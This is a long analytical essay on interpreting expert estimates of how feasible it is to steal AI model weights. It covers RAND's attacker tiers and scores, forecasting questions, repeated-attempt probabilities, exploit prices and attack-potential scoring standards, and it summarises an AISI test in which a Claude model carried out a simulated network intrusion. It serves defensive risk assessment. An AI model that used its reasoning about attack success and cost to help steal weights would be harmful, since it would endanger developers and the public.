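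Multiplying can also give the wrong answer if the expert judged each step on its own. Suppose 100 teams attempt a theft with three steps, and 70 of them would succeed at each step. The number that complete the theft could be as high as 70, if the same 30 teams fail at every step, or as low as 10, if a different 30 fail at each one. Multiplication gives 34, which is correct if the steps are independent. But a team with skill and money usually has them at every step, so the true number is probably above 34.

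An attacker may also be able to try more than one chain of attack. With two unrelated chains, each with a 34% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 57%. RAND acknowledges that its scores for separate attack vectors don't reflect an attacker's ability to combine them creatively.

### Which company the attacker targets

The chance of success also depends on the victim's defences. RAND's box of definitions describes an average technology company at SL1, but the note under the table of scores describes "a single arbitrary target". For example, eight out of ten companies might have weak defences, so that an attack on any one of them has a 90% chance of success, while strong defences at the other two reduce the chance to 5%.

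| How the expert reads the target | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A typical company | 90% | 5 |
| A company drawn at random | 73% | 4 |
| Any company one cares to name, even the best defended | 5% | 1 |

The box is more detailed than the note, and RAND gave it to the experts, so most of them probably pictured the typical company.

But the typical company changes from row to row, because RAND assumes that the victim has whatever defence a vector targets. The assumption is necessary because nobody can rate an attack on hardware security at a company that has none. For OC4, social engineering scores 5 against an ordinary company, while getting into an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside world) scores 2 against a company that has built one. The box doesn't specify how good the assumed defence is.

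A leading AI developer therefore can't look up its own exposure in the table. It may have much better protection than SL1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most such developers might already be taking the measures that their lower levels require. But in 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that leading developers had not yet fully implemented their list of urgent priorities, which included keeping the weights on fewer systems and letting fewer people reach them. A developer that sells access to its model also has to keep it online, which makes the weights harder to isolate.

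Feasibility also depends on the country where the weights are held. RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret, but it warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations in their own country.

RAND still had good reason to use a common baseline. If one expert pictured a startup and another pictured Google, nobody could tell whether their scores for bribery and wiretaps differed because of the attacks or because of the companies. A weakly protected baseline also avoids a circular result. If RAND had scored bribery against a developer with an excellent programme for catching corrupt employees, the score might have been 1, and RAND's rule would then have left that programme out of the requirements because it worked. RAND suggests that organisations use the scores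 for rough calibration and adjust them to their own circumstances and private information.

### What the public can observe

Forecasting sites need questions that somebody can eventually settle, so they ask about thefts that become public. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* has a deadline at the start of 2027. It resolves "yes" if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and "believes that the weights of at least one of its proprietary models were stolen". Thefts that the company never notices or keeps quiet about don't count, and neither do thefts from other developers. A mistaken announcement would count, because the company only has to believe that its weights were stolen.

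The question about Russia has stricter conditions. It requires "confirmed exfiltration", though the thief doesn't have to run the model. The victim must have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train the stolen model. A government, the victim, a major security firm or a major news outlet must also publicly blame Russian actors, and some of these sources need corroboration. Both the theft and the attribution must happen before 2030, so a theft in late 2029 that is first attributed to Russia in 2031 doesn't count.

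Other questions require the weights themselves to appear in public. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether this would happen "via a leak or hack" by 2023. The 57 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved "no". A spy agency could have held a private copy without changing that result. Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked* requires weights that anyone can download, and explicitly excludes a leak that a security researcher only demonstrates.

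These criteria are reasonable for a betting site, but they produce much lower numbers than a feasibility question would. Suppose someone believes there is a 50% chance that a state tries to steal a certain model this year, a 60% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 20% chance that a successful theft becomes public by the end of the year. She would answer 60% if asked how feasible the theft is, but only 6%, the product of all three numbers, if asked whether a theft will happen and be disclosed this year.

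If the year ends without a disclosure, she has learned little about whether a theft took place. Before the year began, she gave theft a 30% chance (50% × 60%). There was a 70% chance of no theft and a 24% chance of a theft that stayed secret, and both lead to a "no". Given a "no", the chance that a theft took place is 24/94, or about 26%. Her estimate has fallen by only about four percentage points, so even several years of "no" would be weak evidence that she had overrated the attackers.

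## Probability of success: per attempt, per campaign or per year

Forecasting sites publish the probability that something will happen by a given date, whereas RAND's scores describe the probability of success in one operation. An expert asked whether a theft is "feasible" might give either.

Suppose everyone has already agreed on the attacker tier, the developer and what counts as a theft. An expert thinks that a criminal gang has a 15% chance of success each time it tries, and that a gang that fails would try twice more. She knows of four gangs that are up to the job. She thinks there is a 30% chance that all four will go after this developer in the coming year, and a 70% chance that none will. If every attempt is independent of the others, her beliefs give four different answers:

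| Probability | What it describes | Her answer | Score on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | One gang mounts one operation | 15% | 1 |
| Per campaign | One gang may try up to three times | 39% | 2 |
| Per year, if the tier tries | At least one of the four gangs succeeds | 86% | 5 |
| Unconditional | At least one gang succeeds, allowing for the 70% chance that none tries | 26% | 2 |

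At RAND's 20% cut-off, the theft counts as infeasible per attempt but feasible by the other three measures, even though the expert's beliefs are the same in each case.

RAND uses the per-attempt probability, which an expert can estimate without guessing how many attackers are interested. But it is the wrong number for deciding how much to spend. In the rule that a measure is worth buying when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, *p* is the unconditional probability that the loss will happen while the measure is in place. For a loss of $200 million, her 15% would justify spending $30 million, and her 26% about $51 million for a year's protection.

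Experts also need to know what counts as one attempt. RAND counts a whole operation, in which a criminal gang might send 300 deceptive emails over several months. An expert who tests companies' security for a living may instead count each email as an attempt and give it a 1% chance of fooling someone. If the emails succeed or fail independently, the operation has a 95% chance of fooling at least one person. The same belief would therefore score 1 if rated per email and 5 if rated per operation.

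### How repetition changes a small probability

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Five attempts at 20% all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Five attempts at 1% leave only a 5% chance. Yet both 1% and 20% can score 1 on RAND's scale. Here are the results for other numbers of attempts:

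| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a better-than-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% | 7 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% | 4 |

A score of 1 can therefore describe both an attacker who needs 69 attempts and one who needs four. The scale is least detailed in the range where the number of attempts matters most.

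The definitions of the security levels raise the same problem. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can likely thwart "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". A defence that stops nine in ten of these operations stops most of them, but if five target the developer in a year, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through and steals the weights.

Repetition may matter even more for amateurs. RAND's lowest tier includes experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately, so a developer may face far more attempts from this tier than from spy agencies. Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 attack vectors. If an amateur's true chance of success on one of those vectors is 0.5%, and 500 amateurs try it in a year, the formula gives a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. That figure may be badly wrong, because 500 attempts to use the same trick on the same company are unlikely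 to be independent.

### What the uncertainty is about

Suppose an expert gives an attack a 20% chance of success because one developer in five has the flaw it needs, and the attack always works where the flaw exists. Five attempts on the same developer then still have a 20% chance of success, because every attempt fails if the flaw isn't there. One attempt on each of five developers chosen at random would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

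Many real cases lie between these extremes. If *e* is the chance that the flaw exists and *x* is the chance that each attempt exploits it when it does, then

P(at least one success against the same developer) = *e* × [1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ].

Three experts could all say 20% for a single attempt and mean quite different things:

| What the expert believes | One attempt | Five attempts on the same developer | Second attempt, if the first fails |
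|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw certainly exists, and each attempt works one time in five | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| There is a 40% chance that the flaw exists, and each attempt then works half the time | 20% | 39% | 12.5% |
| There is a 20% chance that the flaw exists, and every attempt then works | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Anyone who collects such probabilities therefore has to ask what the experts are uncertain about. The last column suggests a simple question: "If the first attempt failed, what chance would you give the second?" An expert who repeats her original number thinks the attempts are independent. If she gives a much lower number, she thinks the outcome depends mostly on something that stays the same from one attempt to the next.

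Attempts can also succeed or fail together because of the attacker's skill rather than a flaw in the target. In that case, a second attempt by the same gang adds little to the chance of success, but an attempt by another gang adds more. The common factor could also be a fact about the technology. If nobody knows whether a new kind of secure chip works, then either most skilled attackers will get past it everywhere or none will, and counting attackers or developers doesn't help much.

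Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed, because a gang that fails may learn how the network is laid out. If its chance rises from 20% on the first attempt to 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% on the next four, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 84%, compared with 67% if each attempt had an independent 20% chance. But the developer may also learn from the attempts it notices.

### Why 100 operations a year are not 100 attempts on one developer

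RAND writes that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Using 100 as the number of attempts in the formula would turn a 5% chance of success per attempt into a 99% chance per year, and nearly every attack vector would look certain to succeed.

But the figure describes a nation's total capacity, and a nation has many targets besides AI developers. For a sense of scale, RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out a total of 231 cyber operations in 2011. RAND doesn't say how many of those were as large as its OC4.

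The size of the operations also makes 100 attempts on one company implausible. A hundred OC4 operations at full size would occupy 10,000 people for a year and cost $1 billion, as much as the largest OC5 operation. A government that wanted one company's weights this badly would probably do better to mount one top-priority operation. A hundred smaller operations would also share tools, staff and intelligence, so their outcomes would be far from independent.

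A more sensible calculation starts with the number of operations aimed at a given developer. Suppose a state directs two of its hundred operations at one AI company, each with a 10% chance of success. If the operations are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. If five states do the same, there are ten operations, and the chance rises to 65%. RAND doesn't estimate how many operations one developer should expect, so a reader who wants a yearly figure needs another source for that number.

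For OC5, the number of attempts is likely to be zero or one. RAND says that even the most advanced states seldom mount such operations, and the tier covers only the handful they consider most important. The yearly risk therefore depends mainly on whether a state considers the developer important enough to target. If an OC5 operation would succeed with 80% probability, and there is a 10% chance that a state will mount one against this developer this year, the unconditional chance of theft this year is 8%. Two experts who agree on these figures could still give different answers, one saying "feasible" because of the 80% and the other "not feasible" because of the 8%.

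### Could but would not

A RAND score already includes the attacker's willingness to use a method, but only "when necessary to steal model weights". The score therefore applies only to an attacker that is after the weights and needs that method to get them. It includes the chance that a spy agency targeting the developer would refuse to send in armed men, but not the chance that no spy agency targets the developer.

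This makes low scores hard to interpret, such as the 2 that military takeover gets for OC5. RAND also gives armed break-in a 2 for OC4 and a 4 for OC5. A 2 could describe either of these invented attackers:

| Attacker | Chance that it could | Chance that it would, if it could | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state whose army could easily seize the building, but whose leaders fear a war | 95% | 25% | 24% | 2 |
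| A gang that would gladly storm the building, but probably couldn't get past the guards | 25% | 95% | 24% | 2 |

Hiring more guards might stop the gang but would hardly affect the army. If war broke out anyway and the leaders' willingness rose to 75%, the state's score would go from 2 to 4 without any change in its army or the building. The gang's score would stay the same.

High scores are easier to interpret. A 4 means that the product is at least 60%, so each probability multiplied to get it must also be at least 60%. If the experts followed RAND's definition, the 4 for armed break-in implies that they think the most capable OC5 attacker would be at least 60% likely to raid a building when it had no other way to get the weights. That is a striking claim about how governments behave, and readers can't see it in the table without doing this arithmetic. The 2 for military takeover is compatible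 with any chance from 20% to 100% that the attacker would attempt one.

Willingness matters for ordinary hacking too. RAND points out that large organisations look for flaws in widely used software because they can use the same flaw in many operations, but that each use risks exposing it. An agency that could use such a flaw against an AI developer might save it for a target it considers more important.

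It also affects the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose the 25% in the table is an outsider's estimate of the chance that the state's leaders are prepared to storm a foreign data centre at all. Under the formula for independent attempts, five operations with a 24% chance of success each have a 75% chance of at least one success. The true chance can't exceed 25%, because leaders who aren't prepared to do it will refuse all five times.

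RAND's 2026 study could cause similar confusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tested each candidate attack vector against several criteria, including feasibility, and military takeover made the final list of 44. Their guide for coding the workshop notes describes the same attack as a "low-probability, high-impact" scenario. The two descriptions are consistent if "feasible" means that some attacker could carry out the attack, but not if it means that an attempt is likely to succeed and "low-probability" also refers to an attempt's chance of success.

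There is a good case for including willingness, because developers want protection from attacks that somebody might carry out. If the scores measured ability alone, military takeover might get a 5 for the strongest states, and RAND's rule would then give developers the same reason to prepare for it as for bribery. Ability and willingness are also hard to separate completely. An attacker who accepts enough casualties can get into almost any building, so an expert can't judge what an attacker is able to do without assuming which risks it will take. Asking about them separately would also double RAND's 190 ratings to 380, and even with 190, most of its experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

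The case for separate questions seems stronger, at least for physical attacks and others that carry high risks for the attacker. Judging whether an attack would work takes different knowledge from judging whether anyone would attempt it. An engineer who designs data centres knows how long the doors would hold, and a former intelligence officer knows what governments have dared to do, but a single score requires each of them to guess at the other's subject. Separate answers also show a developer whether better locks would help. Anyone who wants a single score can multiply the two answers later, but can't recover them from the product. A questioner short of time could ask about willingness only for the few vectors where it is in doubt, once for each attacker tier.

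### Asking experts for success rates

Some researchers have asked security experts how often a specified attack succeeds, without using the word "feasible." A group at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm studied remote code execution, in which an attacker uses a software flaw to run code on someone else's machine.

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, questioned people who had taken part in a cyber defence exercise. Fifteen experts completed the whole questionnaire. It asked about three conditions:

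- whether the target had non-executable memory, a protection that stops a computer from running stored data as if it were a program;
- whether the attacker had access;
- whether there were exploits (ready-made means of attack) for flaws that a standard scoring system rates as high or medium in severity.

The environment of the exercise fixed the other relevant conditions. This ensures that experts picture the same target, because they had all just been working with it. They considered access the most important of the three conditions. The answers apply only to that exercise, so a company with a different network can't simply adopt them.

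In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) drew up 24 scenarios, 16 for attacks on servers and eight for attacks on clients, which are the machines and programs that connect to servers. They used published literature, a pilot study and interviews with experts to choose which conditions to vary.

They combined the answers with Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the researchers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a best estimate and a range. If she is supposed to be 90% sure of her ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true answer. An expert whose ranges contain it only three times in ten gets little or no weight. Among experts who do well, the method favours those with narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by saying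 "between 0 and 100%". RAND's "center of mass" had no such check, so a confident expert with poor judgment could count as much as a careful one.

The expected success rate ranged from 15 to 67% for attacks on servers and from 43 to 67% for attacks on clients, depending on the scenario. On RAND's scale, attacks on servers would score anywhere from 1 to 4. An expert asked to rate "remote code execution against a server" without being told the conditions could therefore defend a score on either side of RAND's cut-off. The study's figures are more useful than a single score because a developer can look for the scenario that resembles its own systems. But the developer still can't tell from a success rate of 43% how likely an attacker is to succeed by trying again.

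The figures are also opinions. Sommestad and colleagues asked experts because nobody had quantitative data on how hard such attacks were. Two of the researchers, Holm and Sommestad, later collected some. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (2017), they ran 1,223 attacks with ready-made exploits chosen from the results of automated scans for flaws. Eight attacks succeeded, or about 0.7%, far below the lowest estimate for servers, which was 15%.

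This result doesn't refute the experts, because the test measured what happens when the attacker runs a ready-made program without adapting it. Holm and Sommestad concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who couldn't adapt the program. An expert who pictures a skilled attacker should give a much higher figure, but someone who pictured a novice and had never seen a test like this might easily have said 15% too.

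The eight successes also show that attempts can be dependent, since all of them used the same exploit. If attempts were independent, a 0.7% chance of success per attempt would give roughly an even chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An attacker who had that exploit and found machines with the matching flaw would have done much better than this, while one who had only the other exploits could have repeated them on the same machines all year without succeeding.

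### A measured rate from a simulated network

Success rates are easier to measure when the attacker is an AI system, because researchers can run it against the same target many times. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates the attack would take human professionals 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

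Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, which would score 2 on RAND's scale, but ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 11% to 60%. That covers RAND's bands for scores of 2 and 3 and about half the band for a score of 1. AISI would need about 80 attempts to narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side of 30%.

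A later version of the model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack…* The new version may well be better, but if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still occur in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The 3 in 10 is a per-attempt probability, measured under conditions unusually favourable to the attacker. AISI built a network with flaws in it, gave the model access and told it to attack. In RAND's terms, the weakness and the attacker's willingness were both certain, so the test measured only ability. There were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed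 against well-defended ones. An expert who starts from 30% for an AI developer's network has to lower it for each of these favourable conditions, and could reasonably end up almost anywhere below it.

Other changes would raise the figure. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expects a higher limit to improve the results, because the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so an expert who counts a useful step as success, as RAND does, would probably put the rate well above 30%.

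The formula for independent attempts suits this test better than most real attacks because the flaws are there every time and each attempt in the simulation starts with a fresh network. In a real company, staff might notice the first attempt and fix the flaw it used before the second. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. The 30% is uncertain, however, and the chance over five attempts would be 44% at 11% per attempt and 99% at 60%.

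## Cost and effort: what the attack requires and who has already paid

AISI expected the model it tested to do better with a higher token limit. Human attackers also tend to do better when they have more to spend, so experts often answer questions about feasibility with a price instead of a probability. Anyone can compare a price with the budget of a criminal gang or a spy agency, but the price means little unless readers know which expenses it includes and how likely an attack with that budget is to succeed.

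### One curve, two questions

A questioner can treat cost as an input or as an output. As an input, the expert gets a budget and has to supply a probability: "If this gang had $1 million, what is the chance that it would obtain a complete copy?" As an output, she gets a probability and has to supply a budget: "How much would the gang need for a 50% chance?" An invented expert might believe the following:

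| Budget | Chance of a complete copy |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% |
| $300,000 | 15% |
| $1 million | 30% |
| $3 million | 50% |
| $10 million | 70% |
| $100 million | 80% |

These points lie on a curve that shows the chance of success, *P(b)*, rising with the budget, *b*. Both questions are about this curve. The answer to the input question is *P*($1 million), or 30%. The answer to the output question is the budget at which *P(b)* is 50%, or $3 million.

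If someone asks her what the theft would cost, she has to choose a row herself. She might say $300,000, because a gang that got lucky could succeed with that much, or $10 million, because she wouldn't expect success for less. A developer who hears "$10 million" may conclude that it can ignore gangs with $1 million, even though she gives such a gang a 30% chance, which is above RAND's cut-off.

A single budget and its probability of success don't show how that probability changes with spending. Suppose two experts both say that $3 million buys a 50% chance. One thinks success depends on buying the right tools, so that $1 million buys a 2% chance and $10 million a 95% chance. The other thinks it is mostly luck, and estimates 40% for $1 million and 60% for $10 million. They agree about $3 million, but their estimates for a gang with $1 million differ by a factor of 20. Asking for the budgets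 that would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance would reveal this difference, and would also show whether an expert thinks no budget gives 90%.

RAND's 2024 study used cost as an input by giving each attacker tier a budget, so its results show roughly how each attack vector's score rises with spending. Bribery scores 1 for OC2, with up to $10,000, and 4 for OC3, with up to $1 million, so the budget for an even chance should lie between those amounts. Military takeover scores 2 even for OC5, which means at most 40%, so it doesn't reach an even chance at any budget in the study. But the tiers also differ in time, staff and access, so money explains only part of each rise.

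The average cost of success differs from the budget needed for an even chance of success. Suppose each attempt costs $100,000 and has an independent 10% chance of success. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds will spend $1 million on average. But a budget of $700,000 gives a 52% chance of success, $1 million gives 65%, and it takes $2.2 million to reach 90%.

As an example of how people judge feasibility by price, RAND gives the statement that "it costs $500,000" to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code remotely. The same spending gives different chances of success, because someone who buys a working exploit is certain to have one, while a team that spends $500,000 looking for a flaw may find nothing.

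### What the price includes

Published prices for exploits vary widely. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) estimates that exploits in a criminal market cost between $150 and $8,000.

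These prices are for different things. Most of the exploits in the criminal market appeared about four months after the flaw became public, by which time careful victims may have fixed it. Crowdfense was buying zero-days, for which victims had no fix to install. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, the highest prices go to exploits that work remotely, need no action by the victim, are reliable and are unlikely to set off an alarm. Part of the price difference therefore reflects a better chance of success. An expert on petty crime could say that an exploit costs a few thousand dollars, and a former intelligence officer could say a few million, and both would be right.

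The price also depends on who has already paid. For states and other well-funded attackers that reuse their tools, RAND argues, the marginal cost of an attack, meaning what one more operation adds to the bill, is much lower than the total cost, which includes developing the tools. Suppose a state spends $2 million on a capability and uses it in 20 operations. Leaving aside small running costs, there are three ways to price an operation:

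| What the expert counts | Cost of one operation |
|---|---|
| The whole capability, as if the state had built it for this operation | $2 million |
| An equal share of the capability | $100,000 |
| Only what the twenty-first operation adds | Almost nothing |

Three experts who know all of these facts could still give three different prices, and the right one depends on the decision. For a developer worried about the state that owns the capability, the relevant price is the marginal cost, because the state has already spent the $2 million whether or not it attacks. If the developer is worried about a gang that doesn't have the capability, the relevant price is the total cost, or what the gang would pay someone else for the tool.

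RAND's argument is strongest for tools that work against many targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that attackers concentrate on widely used software because they must spread the large upfront cost of an exploit over many victims. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. If an AI developer guards its weights with software that nobody else uses, an attacker can't share the cost of defeating it with other operations, so the marginal cost is nearly the same as the total cost. But most developers also use common browsers, phones and operating systems, and a state may already have ways into those.

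### The cost of exposing a tool

"Almost nothing" is too low if using the tool might reveal it, because the attacker would then lose every later operation that needed it. The cost of one more operation is then

marginal cost = running costs + *d* × *V*,

where *d* is the chance that the operation exposes the tool and *V* is what the tool is still worth to its owner. If replacing the capability would cost the state $2 million and there is a 10% chance of exposure, the twenty-first operation costs $200,000, which is twice the equal share. Against a developer that monitors its systems closely, the chance might be 40% and the cost $800,000. Good monitoring therefore makes an attack more expensive even when it comes too late to stop it.

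*V* can also fall, for example when the vendor is going to replace the software next month. The tool will soon be worthless, so its owner loses little by using it now. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that attackers may hold back to protect a capability, or hurry because another attacker might find the same flaw and expose it first. In the example, a 50% chance that someone else will soon expose the tool would halve *V*, and with it the expected loss.

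Experts who score attacks on RAND's scale should not count the loss of an attack tool twice. RAND's definition already includes whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead "given the costs, risk, and capacity requirements". An expert who lowers her estimate of willingness because a state would not want to lose the tool shouldn't lower her score again by counting the lost tool as an expense.

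### Measuring cost by paying people to break in

In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed measuring the cost of an attack with a market instead of asking experts. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He suggested offering rewards to find out roughly what that cost is:

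- For an upper bound, offer a reward to the first person who reports a working exploit. If someone accepts $50,000, a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000.
- For a lower bound, offer a reward for every new vulnerability and repair each one until the reports stop. If nobody comes forward for $50,000, breaking the system probably costs at least that much.

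A developer that doesn't know how large a reward to offer can start low and raise it over time. Schechter cites the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys in its encryption system.

An advantage of this method is that people lose money if they give a wrong answer, but both bounds depend on assumptions. A tester who sells to the developer might refuse to sell to a criminal. The absence of reports may mean that few skilled people looked, and a spy agency with an exploit worth millions has no reason to hand it over for $50,000. Ozment (2004) applied auction theory to Schechter's market to make it more efficient and harder to abuse, but also argued that the concept has some fundamental problems.

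Reused tools also complicate cost thresholds. Schechter writes that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, but he adds in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A state that uses one exploit in 20 operations would violate that assumption.

The method also works better for software that testers can buy and take home than for AI model weights. A developer could invite people to look for flaws in its network, but it could not reasonably pay strangers to bribe its staff. To show that stealing a model costs at least $200 million, the developer would also have to offer that much for each new way in.

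The adversary work factor measures an attacker's effort instead of money. Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood presented a paper on it at a workshop in Ireland in September 2000, according to the *NSPW 2000* listing in the computer science bibliography dblp. A course page from Bellevue University quotes their hypothesis that work factor is "a quantifiable metric" that gives insight into the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex information systems. The page compares work factor to Underwriters Laboratory's ratings for safes, which specify how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt.

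One can measure work factor by hiring a team to attack a system and recording how much effort it takes. The result depends on the team. A better team might have needed only 50 hours to get in where this one took 300, and a team that gives up after 300 hours shows only that it would have needed longer. A company's network also changes every week, unlike a safe, which stays the same after its test. And a team that has broken in once will need much less effort the second time, so a figure for work factor has to specify whether it includes the effort of finding the method.

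### Attack potential: adding up the effort

RAND's scale rates how likely an attacker with given resources is to succeed. Evaluators who certify the security of products usually start with a successful attack instead and add up what it requires, which gives a score called attack potential. Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying IT products, sets out the calculation in its evaluation method, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 18045. According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024), the Common Criteria and ISO/IEC texts don't differ in content.

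The road vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) uses a similar calculation. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, a catalogue entry for the standard, explains that it treats risk as a combination of an attack's feasibility and its impact. The standard recommends three ways to rate feasibility, and attack potential is one of them. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reproduce its points. In both systems the evaluator chooses one level for each of five factors and adds the points:

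| Factor | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 17 for up to six months, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | The same |
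| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | The same points, but the top two levels are "confidential" and "strictly confidential" |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack can't succeed) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | The same |

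The least obvious factor in the Common Criteria is window of opportunity, which covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples of it the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten samples, "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred. "Unlimited" also requires that the attacker runs no risk of detection during access.

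The total then determines the rating:

| Total points | Attack potential required (Common Criteria) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | High |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20 to 24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

The word "high" has opposite meanings in the two columns. In the Common Criteria, it means that the attacker needs a lot. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that in the vehicle standard, high feasibility means that an attack takes little effort. An attack with 22 points is therefore rated "High" under the Common Criteria and "Low" under the vehicle standard, even though both ratings describe the same level of difficulty.

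Suppose someone wants to read the address book in a car's entertainment system. This takes an expert (6) four weeks (4), with documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), moderate access to the device (4) and specialised equipment (4). The scores total 21 in both systems, so the attack potential is High and the feasibility is Low.

If the work takes five weeks instead of four, time scores 7 points under the Common Criteria and the total rises to 24, which is still High. The vehicle standard has no level between one month and six, so the points for time jump from 4 to 17, the total rises to 34, and the feasibility rating falls to Very low. If an expert isn't sure whether the job would take four weeks or five, the choice between them can therefore move the total well past a rating boundary.

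Common Criteria evaluators compare an attack's point total with the strength of the attacker that the product is supposed to resist. A product that claims the highest level of resistance fails the evaluation if an attack with 21 points succeeds. The Common Criteria describe the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allow evaluators to choose values between the levels or adjust them to the type of technology.

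### What the total hides

Adding points assumes that a shortage of one thing can be made up with more of another, at a fixed rate. Sometimes it can. The Common Criteria note that expertise or equipment may replace time. But two attacks with the same total can call for very different attackers:

| Requirement | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than six months (19) | Up to a day (0) |
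| Expertise | Layman (0) | Expert (6) |
| Knowledge | Public (0) | Sensitive (7) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Bespoke (7) |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

A patient amateur could carry out attack A but would have no chance at attack B. Extra time also can't always make up for not knowing a secret. Suppose an attack is trivial for anyone who knows a code that the maker has told to three people. The attack scores 11 points for requiring "Critical" knowledge and 0 on every other factor, so it requires only Enhanced-Basic potential, and the vehicle standard rates its feasibility as High. But it may be impossible for anyone who can't get the code. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reports that Schröder and Breier, who studied attacks on machine learning in automated driving, concluded that one value can't express an attacker's effort.

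The scales also barely distinguish among the most capable attackers. Any attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points for time, so RAND's OC4 operations, which last a year, would get the same points as its OC5 operations, which last years. Adding multiple experts brings the total to 27, which is already Beyond High, before counting knowledge, access or equipment. Every total from 25 to the maximum of 57 gets that rating. Attack potential therefore has the same problem with very difficult attacks that RAND's scale has with very unlikely ones. This matters more for model weights than for a bank card, because the question about weights is often which states could steal them.

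*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) gives a different version of the vehicle standard's time scale, with levels that extend to three and ten years. This version may come from a draft, since the table's annex letter is also different. Longer levels would help distinguish states from one another, but they would also change the ratings of ordinary attacks. In this version, a six-month job gets 4 points instead of 17.

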